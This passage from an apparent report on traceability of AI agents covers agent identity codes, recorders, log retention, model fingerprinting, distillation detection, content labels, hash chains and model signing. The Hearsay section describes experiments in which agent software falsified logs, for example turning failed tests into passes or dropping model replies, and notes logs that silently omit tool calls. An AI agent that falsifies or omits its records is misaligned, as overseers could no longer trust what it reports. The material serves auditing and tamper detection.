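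The standard is far from that aim because no company has to follow it. 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) gives its number as GB/Z 185-2026, and GB/Z marks a guiding technical document. By 23 July the organisers had issued just over 2,000 identity codes, about a fiftieth of the number of agents in the one company the Ant executive described. Zhu Meina, an official at the market regulator, told reporters that the regulator would make the identity-code standards mandatory at a suitable time. The regulator is also speeding up work on standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them, which would be more directly relevant to traceability.

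An investigator can use a code to identify which agent acted, but not who gave the agent permission or for what purpose. A 虎嗅网 commentary makes the same point about a platform that China's internet registry opened in September, which verifies agents' identities and keeps a transparent log but doesn't approve what they do. The commentary describes accountability as the least mature part of the system, behind identity and authorisation.

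Other standards are meant to fill the gap. 张雨亭 reports that a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for agent applications is in preparation. At the Shanghai conference, an industry association started work on two voluntary standards, one on agents' identity and authorisation and one on their security while running. According to 崔爽, the second follows a task from the user's original intention through the agent's planning, tool calls and execution to the result. If its drafters require log entries for those stages, the standard will call for something close to the seven fields for the refund agent.

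Version 3.0 of TC260's framework names three problems with an agent's identity that can mislead an investigator: hijacked credentials, impersonation and excessive authority. In a log, the first two look like normal work by the right agent. According to 虎嗅网, the framework covers the risks of agents from design and deployment through instructions, planning, tool calls, memory and output to retirement. Retirement matters because a customer may complain about a refund months after the shop has replaced the agent, and the shop will then need the old agent's identity and records.

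### Driving recorders as a product test

Car makers already have to meet a testable traceability requirement. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets the conditions for approving *automated lane keeping systems*, which steer, brake and accelerate for the driver on suitable roads. It requires each car with such a system to have a recorder called a *data storage system for automated driving*.

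The regulation lists the events that trigger an entry, including switching the system on or off, a request that the driver take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a severe failure. Another is a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, in which the car brings itself to a stop, for example because the driver hasn't responded. Each entry contains the event, any reason for it, the date, and the time accurate to within one second. If several events share a timestamp, the entries must show their order. The software version in use at the time must also be identifiable.

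Investigators must be able to retrieve the data after an impact as severe as those in the UN's frontal and side crash tests, even if the car's main power supply no longer works. When the memory is full, the recorder may overwrite only the oldest entries. A note in the regulation suggests that 2,500 timestamps would cover about six months of use. The recorder also needs "adequate" protection against manipulation, such as erasing data. This is the vaguest of these requirements and the one testers are most likely to disagree on.

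China's GB 44497-2024, a mandatory standard for the same kind of recorder, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to passenger and goods vehicles with automated driving systems. The recorder must log single events, such as the system switching on or asking the driver to take over, and must record continuous data around a collision on the vehicle's movements, the state of the automated system and the surroundings. The standard also sets requirements for data storage and reading, information security and crash resistance, and specifies how to test them. A laboratory can therefore trigger each event, put the recorder through a crash test, read out the data and compare it with what happened.

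The UN recorder works largely because it only has to show whether the driver or the system was in control, and whether the system had asked the driver to take over. A few words and a timestamp are enough for that. The entries don't explain why, for example, the system failed to brake for a lorry, and the regulation doesn't require them to.

A lane keeping system can do only a few things, so the drafters could list the important events in advance. This is harder for a general-purpose agent, which may be able to send emails, change databases and write programs. 虎嗅网 points out that an agent can also gain new abilities from one day to the next while keeping the same name. An agent that only read emails in the morning may be sending them by the afternoon, and a list of events from the day of approval would not include sending them.

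A collision also triggers the recorder, whereas a wrong refund sets off no sensor, and the shop may not notice it until the accounts don't balance at the end of the month. An agent's recorder therefore can't rely on a trigger and has to keep much more data, most of which nobody will ever need. IMDA warns that organisations struggle to extract anything useful from such large logs and advises them to prioritise high-risk actions such as payments and database changes.

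A car maker is also responsible for the whole recorder, while the evidence about an agent may be spread across the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent, the shop and the bank. No authority approves the combination before customers start using it.

Regulators could still borrow the method for agents with narrow jobs. A standard for refund agents could require a log entry for every payment order, every approval and every change to the spending limit, and a laboratory could stage each of these events and check that the log recorded it. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng says version 3.0 of the Chinese framework lists agents and robots separately because what they do in virtual space now has effects in the physical world. A good place for regulators to start their list of events is with effects as definite as a payment or an unlocked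 door.

### How long to keep the records

The refund log contains the customer's name, messages, purchases and part of a card number. It also shows how quickly employee 23 approves refunds, which a manager could use to monitor staff. EU data protection law lets a company keep personal data only as long as needed for a stated purpose, and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. IMDA, however, recommends preventing anyone from deleting the records of an agent's failures.

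Deleting all records after six months would protect privacy but leave many disputes without evidence. Buyers in the EU have at least two years to claim for faulty goods, so a customer could legitimately ask in month 20 why an agent refused a refund in month three. A shop that kept everything for two years could answer, but anyone who broke into its systems would find two years of private conversations.

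The shop can set different retention periods for the seven fields. It could keep the customer's messages for six months, and the time, version, amount, approval and result for two years under a case number instead of a name. In month 20 it could still show that an agent running version 7 refused the refund and that no employee reviewed the refusal, but not what the customer had written, so it couldn't settle whether the agent misread the message. When a customer complains, the shop should suspend deletion for that case, because otherwise the evidence could be deleted before a slow complaints department gets to it.

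Replacing the name with a case number doesn't make the data anonymous as long as the shop can look up who the customer was. The shop should store the link between the number and the customer separately, limit who can use it and log each use. If the customer requests erasure, the shop may then be able to delete the link and the messages while keeping the record of what its agent did. Whether that is enough depends on the remaining data, since a €480 refund for a coffee machine on a particular day may identify a customer in a small town.

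A tester can check retention and deletion by picking cases that are seven months old. The shop fails if it can't produce the fields it promised to keep or if it still has the customer's messages. The tester should also check the backups, where deleted conversations often remain.

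## Traceability of data, models and generated content

Suppose the online shop's agent approves another refund after a customer sends a photograph of a coffee machine with a cracked water tank. A complete log will show that the agent opened the photograph and ordered the payment, but not whether the photograph came from a camera or an image generator, which company trained the agent's model, or what data the company used. To establish provenance, an investigator needs different evidence for the photograph, the model and the training data.

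### Training data

A *lineage record* lists the source of a piece of data and every step that changed it. For a web page, it might include the address, the date of collection, the program that removed the advertisements and the version of the training set that contains the text. *Dataset documentation* describes a whole collection, including who gathered it, how, for what purpose and what it leaves out. A hospital can use the documentation to check whether a set of skin photographs includes enough dark skin, but would need the lineage records to find out how one patient's photograph got into the set.

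China's recommended standard GB/T 45652-2025, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025. The 2024 draft, available in English as CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), shows how compliance was meant to be tested. Providers would have to record the address of every web source, the name and supplier of every dataset from another organisation, and the service and user ID associated with every text from a user. They would also have to attach this information to each sample.

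Under the draft, a tester draws at least 100 processed samples from each type of source and checks that the attached information is correct. If all 100 pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the samples from that type of source are wrong. The tester also compares some of the web data with the recorded addresses, and one mismatch means a fail. This comparison is stricter than the sampling test in GB/T 45654-2025, which a false record can pass. But the draft gives no sample size for it, and an honest provider could fail because a news site had rewritten its page. Keeping a dated copy of each page would protect the provider but would take up storage.

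Only a tester with inside access can do any of this, but the EU AI Act makes some information about training data public. Since August 2025, it has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the Commission's template, companies name the main public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

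A newspaper publisher that finds its own domain in that list has a written admission to show a court. If the domain is missing, the publisher can't rule out that its site was used, because the site may have fallen just below the top 10%. Even server records of visits from the company's crawler don't establish whether the company trained on what it collected.

### Model versions and component lists

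A model's *hash* identifies its version, but its product name doesn't, because the provider can replace the model behind the name overnight. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are for practical purposes identical. Anyone who downloads open weights can compute the hash and compare it with the one the developer published. Customers of a closed service can't do this because they never receive the file.

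Many companies also keep an inventory of the components in their software, known as a *bill of materials*, so that they can find every product that contains a faulty part. The two main formats now cover AI. Version 3.0 of SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024. An entry for a model can include its type, its known limitations and a link to each dataset used in training. CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since 2023 and lets a developer list the earlier components from which a component was derived.

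If a dataset turns out to contain stolen medical records, a company with good inventories can find within minutes every model it uses that was trained on that dataset. A tester can check the listed files by computing their hashes, but finding what the developer left out is much harder. For example, a company could fine-tune somebody else's open model, list the result as its own work and still produce an inventory that passes every format check.

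### Testing whether one model derives from another

Investigators can't use hashes to expose that company, because changing a single weight changes the file's hash. They need a sign of origin that survives changes to the model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes two kinds. A model *watermark* is a signal that the developer plants in the model. It may affect performance, and it can't help trace models already released without one. A *fingerprint* relies on features the model already has, so the developer doesn't have to prepare anything.

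Watermark quality is easy to turn into testable criteria. MPAI, an association that develops technical standards, wants a specification to include the rates of missed detections and false alarms, and a list of the modifications the watermark should survive, with the range of each. One modification it gives as an example is randomly removing 25% of a neural network's connections.

Testers also have to agree on what "derived" means. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by processing an existing one, for example by training it further or storing its weights at lower precision. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) also counted as relatives some distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model. A match in the *Stemma* test therefore can't settle whether somebody copied the weights or only trained on the outputs,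 which may matter a great deal in court.

Stemma checks whether a suspect model makes the same unusual mistakes as the original model, without needing the suspect model's weights. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. The tester puts these questions to the suspect model, with the options in different orders, and counts how often it gives the same wrong answers.

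Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of public models, 98 of them related. At a threshold that would falsely flag 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs, while four earlier methods found between 7% and 19%. Part of that gap arose because the testers had to phrase questions differently for different models. When all the models received plain prompts, the best earlier method found 81.6% and Stemma found 89.8%.

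Even a 1% false alarm rate can produce many false accusations when a developer screens many models. If a developer tests 1,000 models and ten of them derive from its own, it would find about nine of the ten and wrongly accuse the makers of about ten others. Zhang and colleagues say a Stemma score should not be the sole basis for attribution or enforcement. They also didn't test Stemma against a company that knows which kinds of questions to expect and trains its model to answer them differently.

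### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to one model (the teacher), saves the answers and trains another model (the student) on them. The developer never has the teacher's files, and the student can have a different design and entirely different weights. The student's bill of materials can list every file accurately without showing where the answers came from.

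A few rules call for providers to identify the AI models whose output they trained on. The Chinese draft required providers to record the version of any AI model whose output they used for fine-tuning, and the date they obtained it. The EU template has an entry for any general-purpose models on the market that providers used to generate training data. A company that broke another company's terms of service by training on its model's output has a reason to leave these entries blank, so a regulator would need some way to check them.

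Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, looked for traces in the student's behaviour. Their team included a researcher from OpenAI, one of the companies trying to prevent distillation. The method measures how surprising the student finds a text by the probabilities it gives to each successive token. If ℓ is the average surprise per token, the score for a text from a possible teacher is

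score = ℓ(older version of the student) − ℓ(student)

A high score means the student predicts that teacher's style much better than the older version did. Without this comparison, the method tends to pick whichever teacher writes the most predictable text.

When choosing from a list of candidates, the method identified the right teacher out of four for all 19 student models that the researchers had trained themselves. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it.

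Investigators usually need to know whether the student learned from any of the candidates at all, which is harder to determine. To test this, Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list in half of the cases. The method gave the right yes-or-no answer in 63 of 76 cases when they had calibrated it on other students of the same teacher. When the teacher was new to the method, it was right in only 46 of 76, compared with 38 expected from guessing. The stricter test they used for accusations then identified the wrong teacher for five of the 19 students. One reason is that some teachers leave much stronger traces than others. The method detected all the students of two reasoning models, but only one of the seven students of Meta's Llama 3.3.

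The method also depends on seeing the teacher's reasoning. It never identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher when given only that model's final answers, without the chain of thought. Many closed models show customers only a final answer or a summary of the reasoning, so the method would probably struggle to identify the teachers whose owners care most about distillation. It also needs word probabilities from the student, which a commercial service may not provide.

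SCOUT, the method Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) present in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, needs only the student's text to identify its teacher. It looks for recurring sentence patterns and can return no answer when the evidence is weak. It consistently identified the teacher of publicly released models that had been trained further after distillation. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) requires the student's weights but not the teacher's.

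These studies mostly assume a single teacher model, whereas a company may use several, some of them trained on each other's outputs. Rawat and colleagues found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, but they treat this finding as preliminary for that reason. The methods seem good enough to choose which companies to investigate, but not to prove that a company trained its model on another's outputs. To prove it, an auditor could compare the suspected student's training files with the teacher company's records of which accounts sent unusually many questions.

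### Labels, metadata and watermarks

Providers have three main ways to mark a picture, recording or text as AI-generated. They can add a label that people see or hear, put a note in the file's *metadata* (the descriptive data stored alongside the content), or hide a watermark in the content itself.

| Mark | Who can read it | How ordinary use can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Anyone who looks | Somebody crops a picture or shares a clip from the middle of a video |
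| Metadata | Anyone with suitable software | A website converts the file, or somebody takes a screenshot |
| Watermark | Usually only someone with the provider's detector | Heavy compression, cropping or rewriting weakens the signal |

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) lists three desirable properties of a mark on an image: it survives changes, nobody can forge it, and anyone can check it. The paper found no existing scheme with all three. Signed metadata in the industry format C2PA can't be forged and anyone can check it, but it is easily lost, while watermarks survive much better.

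How well a watermark survives editing depends on the type of content. In 2023, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria reported an image watermark that was still detectable more than 90% of the time after a picture was cropped to a tenth of its content, with fewer than one false alarm per million images. Watermarks are harder to detect in edited text. A group at the University of Maryland reported in the same year that as few as 25 tokens of unedited text could be enough to detect its watermark. After people had thoroughly paraphrased the text, detection took about 800 tokens on average, at one false alarm per 100,000, so a paraphrased email would usually be too short.

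### China's labelling rules

China requires visible labels and metadata but leaves watermarks optional. Its labelling measures and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 both took effect on 1 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the standard, which is specific enough for a tester to check labels by measuring their size and duration.

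| Content | Visible or audible label |
|---|---|
| Text | Wording such as "AI generated", or a superscript "AI", at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Image | Wording at an edge or corner, with letters at least 5% as high as the shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long-short-short (Morse code for "AI"), at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle |
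| Video | Wording at an edge or corner of the opening frame, of the same minimum height, for at least two seconds |
| Virtual scene | Wording at an edge or corner of the opening frame, of the same minimum height |

On an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the letters must be at least 54 pixels high. A half-hour video can comply by showing the label for two seconds at the start, so a clip shared from minute ten will have no label.

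The metadata must contain a field whose name includes "AIGC", for "AI-generated content". *Label* is 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be and 3 if it is suspected to be. *ContentProducer* identifies the service that made the content, and *ProduceID* is the number that service assigned to it. *ContentPropagator* and *PropagateID* record the same information for the platform that distributed it. Two reserved fields can hold information that protects the label's integrity, but companies don't have to use them.

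Platforms also have duties under Article 6 of the measures, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). They must check the metadata of what users post. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform adds a notice that it is. If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content AI-generated, the platform adds a notice that it may be. If the platform finds only a visible label or other traces, it can mark the content as suspected AI-generated. A tester can post one file for each case and check whether the right notice appears.

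Article 9 of the rules also allows a provider to supply AI content without a visible label to a user who asks for it, as long as the service agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. Article 10 requires the user to declare the content when posting it, and prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels.

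Cost shaped the design of China's labeling rules. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the regulator's technology chief explains that platforms don't have to detect AI content, and that the metadata records only the most recent platform to distribute a file. If a video spreads through five platforms, an investigator can identify the producer and the fifth platform from the file, but would have to ask the companies about the other four.

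### Enforcement in 2026

In April 2026, China's internet regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI. HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) reports that in the first phase officials removed over six million items, took down nine open-source datasets, and acted against more than 26,000 accounts and 14,000 AI products. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives totals of 5.61 million items, over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, but HKCNA attributes these figures to the second phase. In an earlier drive against false content without AI labels, officials dealt with 13,421 accounts.

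These figures show that the regulator is active, but they do not measure how well labelling works. The 2026 campaign also covered violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children, and the number of removals does not show how much unlabelled content remains. Inspectors could test labelling directly by generating 300 images with popular services, posting them on each large platform and counting how many appear with the right notice.

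People can mislead others by posting AI-generated fakes or by claiming that genuine content is AI-generated. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes 14 cases that the police published in August. In one, a man in Henan used AI to make a fake video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In another, a man in Jiangsu falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated.

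### Article 50 and its code of practice

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form, using technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. Organisations using the systems must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

The Act doesn't define the four adjectives further, so most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts wrote. For images, audio, video and text in files that can carry metadata, companies that sign the code generally have to use both signed metadata and a watermark, because neither is sufficient alone. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only above 200 tokens. Given the Maryland results, a text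 just over that limit could easily lose its watermark when somebody rewrites it. The code acknowledges that watermarks are less reliable in plain text, and it lets providers restrict the detector for these watermarks to verified experts such as fact-checkers.

Signatories must also offer a detector, free of charge in most cases, that reports whether each result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Forensic detectors, which look for signs of AI in unmarked content, are optional because the drafters didn't consider them mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can show compliance through their own documented tests, which authorities may review. One company could therefore test its watermark on lightly compressed images, while another uses images that users have cropped, resized and reposted several times.

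By 18 November 2026, the code's section for providers had 103 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Each provider's detector recognises that provider's own marks. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, notes that fact-checkers therefore have to upload an image to one system after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to introduce a way of directing people to the right detector.

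### An unlabelled fake and a mislabelled photograph

The shop's agent finds no label on the photograph of the cracked water tank. The customer may have taken it with an old phone. An image generator may also have made it, and either the generator never adds metadata or a messaging app removed it. The agent can't tell from the missing label which of these happened.

Across all users, a missing label could be weak evidence that an image is genuine if nearly all AI images kept their labels. Suppose 20 of every 100 images on a platform are AI-generated. If 18 of the 20 still have a readable label, 2 of the 82 unlabelled images are AI-generated, or about 2%. If only 6 do, 14 of the 94 unlabelled images are AI-generated, or about 15%. These percentages are averages, and most users have no reason to hide where a picture came from. Someone trying to cheat the shop does, and will probably choose an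 image without a label. A missing label therefore proves nothing about where this photograph came from, and a rule that treated unlabelled images as genuine would mainly help people who cheat.

The opposite error, treating a real photograph as AI-generated, can harm an honest customer. A platform or shop may wrongly suspect the photograph, or somebody may put a false label on it. If a watermark detector wrongly flagged one real photograph in 1,000, a platform that receives ten million real photographs a day would mislabel 10,000 of them. In China, the platform would also have to record its suspicion in the file's metadata, so the mistake could stay with the photograph when it is shared. Because the metadata names only the latest platform, the photographer might not be able to find out who made the mistake.

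Some images that AI has partly edited have no clearly correct label. If a photographer uses AI to remove a lamp post from a street photo, the label "AI-generated" is misleading, but omitting a label is arguably misleading too. The EU code encourages providers to record what their system changed, such as "object removal". The Chinese *Label* field records how certain it is that AI was involved, but not how much of the picture AI made.

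A useful test would therefore set a separate limit for each error. The tester could take 1,000 AI images and 1,000 genuine photographs, resize, compress and crop them as ordinary users do, and post them. The platform might have to label at least 95% of the AI images and no more than one of the photographs. As with the paired refusal tests in GB/T 45654-2025, a platform couldn't pass by treating everything alike. The tester should also measure how long the platform takes to correct a wrong label, because a news photograph loses most of its value if the correction takes a week.

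The owner of a photograph needs positive evidence to show that it is genuine. Some cameras now sign each picture as they take it, but a valid signature shows only that a particular camera took the picture, and the camera may have been pointing at a screen. A company accused of faking a video can provide the unedited footage and introduce the people who filmed it. A shop handling a €480 claim for a coffee machine could ask the customer to send the machine back instead of relying on a photograph.

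## Logs and files that reveal tampering

The online shop's log lists employee 23 as the approver of a €480 refund. If the employee denies approving it, the shop has to show that nobody changed the log afterwards. An administrator with full access to the shop's computers could change the log in seconds.

Tampering is hard to prevent. Some cloud storage services can lock a file so that nobody can change or delete it for a fixed period, which is a form of tamper-resistance. But the shop's own software handles each entry before it reaches the locked storage, and someone has to be able to repair that software, so that person could alter entries before they are locked. Most record-keeping mechanisms therefore provide tamper-evidence instead, which means an administrator can still change an entry but a later check will reveal the change.

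The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, requires tamper-evident audit records in a draft on identity management for AI agents. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines six claims that companies often make about their agents, including that their logs are "complete and tamper-proof". Zhao and colleagues consider the "tamper-proof" part impossible to establish. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging but doesn't mention tamper-evidence. Two logging standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, were still drafts at the end of 2025. By September 2026, the first had reached its final draft and the second was awaiting approval.

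### Hashes and hash chains

Detecting tampering starts with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 32-byte hash whatever the size of the input. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

Storing a hash next to each log entry achieves little, because an administrator who changes the entry can also replace its hash. In a *hash chain*, each hash covers the previous hash as well as the new entry. Suppose the refund log has four entries: the agent proposes the refund (e₁), employee 23 approves it (e₂), the agent orders the payment (e₃) and the bank accepts it (e₄). If H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", the log stores:

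- h₁ = H(e₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)
- h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄)

The administrator now replaces e₂ with e₂′, which names employee 31. The result of a check depends on how many hashes the administrator also recalculates. A prime marks each recalculated value.

| What the administrator replaces | What a verifier finds |
|---|---|
| e₂ only | H(h₁ ‖ e₂′) does not match the stored h₂ |
| e₂ and h₂ | H(h₂′ ‖ e₃) does not match the stored h₃ |
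| e₂, h₂ and h₃ | H(h₃′ ‖ e₄) does not match the stored h₄ |
| e₂, h₂, h₃ and h₄ | Everything in the log matches, but h₄′ differs from any copy of h₄ kept elsewhere |

Recalculating a whole chain is quick, so a chain that only the operator holds gives no protection against the operator.

Some systems protect their logs with a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a trial of five kinds of alteration to ten-entry logs, with 100 attempts at each, in which the software detected all 500. The result applies only to attackers without the key. The operator's software needs the key to write the log, so a dishonest operator could still rewrite everything. None of the five alterations removed entries from the end, which would have left a shorter chain with no broken links. Repeating the same alteration 100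 times adds little because the calculation gives the same answer each time, so a tester learns more by trying more kinds of alteration.

### Merkle trees

To check one old entry in a hash chain, a verifier has to repeat every later step up to the latest hash. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the same four entries, the operator calculates:

- a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃) and d = H(e₄)
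- p = H(a ‖ b) and q = H(c ‖ d)
- r = H(p ‖ q), called the *root*

Changing e₂ changes b, p and r, while a, c, d and q stay the same. To prove that the log contains e₂, the operator provides a and q. The verifier calculates b from e₂, then p, then r, and compares r with a root from a source the verifier trusts.

Proving that an entry is in a log of four takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. This lets a customer in a dispute check one refund without receiving the other records in the log.

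The tree also lets an auditor check that entries have only been appended to a log. Suppose the auditor recorded the root p when the log held only e₁ and e₂. When the log has four entries, the operator supplies q and the auditor checks that H(p ‖ q) equals the new root r. If the operator has altered e₂ since then, they cannot find a q that passes this check. For the log of 1,048,576 entries, such a proof needs at most 21 hashes.

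### Why an outsider has to hold the latest value

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these layers on a simulated agent's log of 10,000 events, tampering at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed every swap of two events, but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last event because no later hash covered that event. Adding a Merkle root for every batch of 100 events revealed both.

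Neither layer revealed a *fork*, in which an operator keeps two internally correct versions of the log and shows them to different people. The researchers detected all ten forks, but only by comparing the logs with roots they had published on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that the operator can't rewrite.

Recording an event with all the layers took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. An operator can still rewrite events recorded since the last published root. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, that leaves up to 100 seconds of events unprotected.

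The witness that keeps the roots could be a blockchain, a timestamping service, an auditor or the shop's bank. At 32 bytes each, the roots would take up almost no space. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a witness, and they didn't test it against the cheaper options. The witness has to be independent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log controlled by the operator still requires people to trust the operator.

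### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

Websites already depend on a system of this kind. A browser verifies a bank's website by checking that a certification authority has issued a certificate for the bank's address. If an authority issues one to a fraudster by mistake, the fraudster can impersonate the bank. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed timestamp, and browsers can refuse certificates without one. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates.

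*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) states that the logs neither prevent nor detect wrongly issued certificates, so someone has to check the logs for them. A dishonest log could also show different versions to different people, who would discover this only by comparing the roots they had received.

Web browsers give certificate authorities a strong reason to log every certificate, but AI logs mostly lack an equivalent. For refunds, the bank could play that role by refusing any payment order without a signed receipt from an independent log. This would prevent an agent from leaving a payment out of the log, though it could still leave out a conversation.

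### Valid logs with missing or false entries

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including false statements. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on the software that runs an agent and records its work. In 14 runs they made the software leave out a reply from the model, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain check, because nobody had changed them since the software wrote them. A separate ledger of what passed between the software and the model exposed all 28 falsifications.

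Such gaps also occur by accident. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, the records kept by SWE-agent, a widely used program, left out tool calls that the model had made, with no sign that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Checking a log against a second record reveals tampering more reliably than reading the log carefully. When the researchers altered records in one place, the best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations and a panel of people noticed 37%. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing records with the ledger revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

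The ledger can contain falsehoods too. In one experiment, the software changed failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so the ledger recorded the false results. A separate list of the programs that had run and their exit codes revealed all 11 cases. An operator could also rewrite the ledger. To check for this, the researchers compared it with the model provider's own copies of 708 exchanges, and all of them matched.

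Zhao and colleagues prove that better cryptography can't solve the problem of missing entries. Suppose an agent sent two emails in March, both with approval. In a second scenario, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both scenarios, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict. "Every email had approval" would be wrong in the second scenario and "some email lacked approval" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". A record from the mail server would show whether the third email was sent, provided that the server is accurate and outside the operator's control.

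A claim that every email was approved is easier to disprove than to support. One email with no approval disproves it, as long as the list of approvals is complete. To support it, an auditor needs evidence covering every email.

### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

The shop has a duty to delete customers' messages, but removing text from an entry in a hash chain changes the entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, avoids this problem by chaining a hash of the content and storing the encrypted content separately. It can erase the content and keep the hash, so the chain still verifies, and it adds an entry recording the erasure. With this design, the shop could delete a customer's message and still prove that its agent refused a refund in March.

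A hash can reveal a short or predictable message, because anyone can hash likely messages and compare the results with it. The shop can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each message before hashing it, and erasing that value together with the message.

### Signed model files

People can use a hash to detect a change to a model file only if they know the correct hash. An attacker who replaces a model on a download site may also be able to replace the hash published beside it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* reports that attackers have already exploited weaknesses in how people share open models.

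A *digital signature* also proves who vouches for the file. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if the file has changed or the signer used a different key.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its tool for signing models of any format or size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the tool, says NVIDIA is adopting the standard behind it for its model catalogue. Developers can use their own long-term keys or Sigstore, a service that lets them sign with an existing online account. Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes and records the signature in a public log, so developers don't have to guard a key for years.

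To verify a model with Sigstore, the user states whose signature to expect and which service confirms that person's identity, as the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. Without this step, an attacker could alter a model, sign it under another name and pass the check.

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe, since a developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor. Sharif, who has proposed a broader scheme to the IETF, notes that Sigstore covers neither the answers a model gives nor the origin of its training data. Someone who steals the developer's key or account can also produce valid signatures. A public log lets the developer discover signatures that the developer didn't make, but only if someone checks the log.

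Companies may also have to keep signed records for longer than the signature algorithm stays secure. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery that affects encryption algorithms now in use. The agency didn't name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether the discovery affects signatures. A company that must keep records for ten years needs a way to protect old ones with a new algorithm before the old algorithm fails. In Certificate Transparency, for example, if a log's algorithm has to be abandoned, the log must stop accepting entries and its operator should start a new one.

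### Chips that confirm what they are running

Customers of a closed service never receive the model file, so they can't check its signature. *Hardware attestation* gives them other evidence, in five steps:

1. The processor sets up a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area whose memory it encrypts so that the computer's operator can't read or change it.
2. As software loads into this area, the hardware calculates its hash.
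3. The verifier sends a random number.
4. The chip signs the hash and the number with a key that is built to stay inside the hardware.
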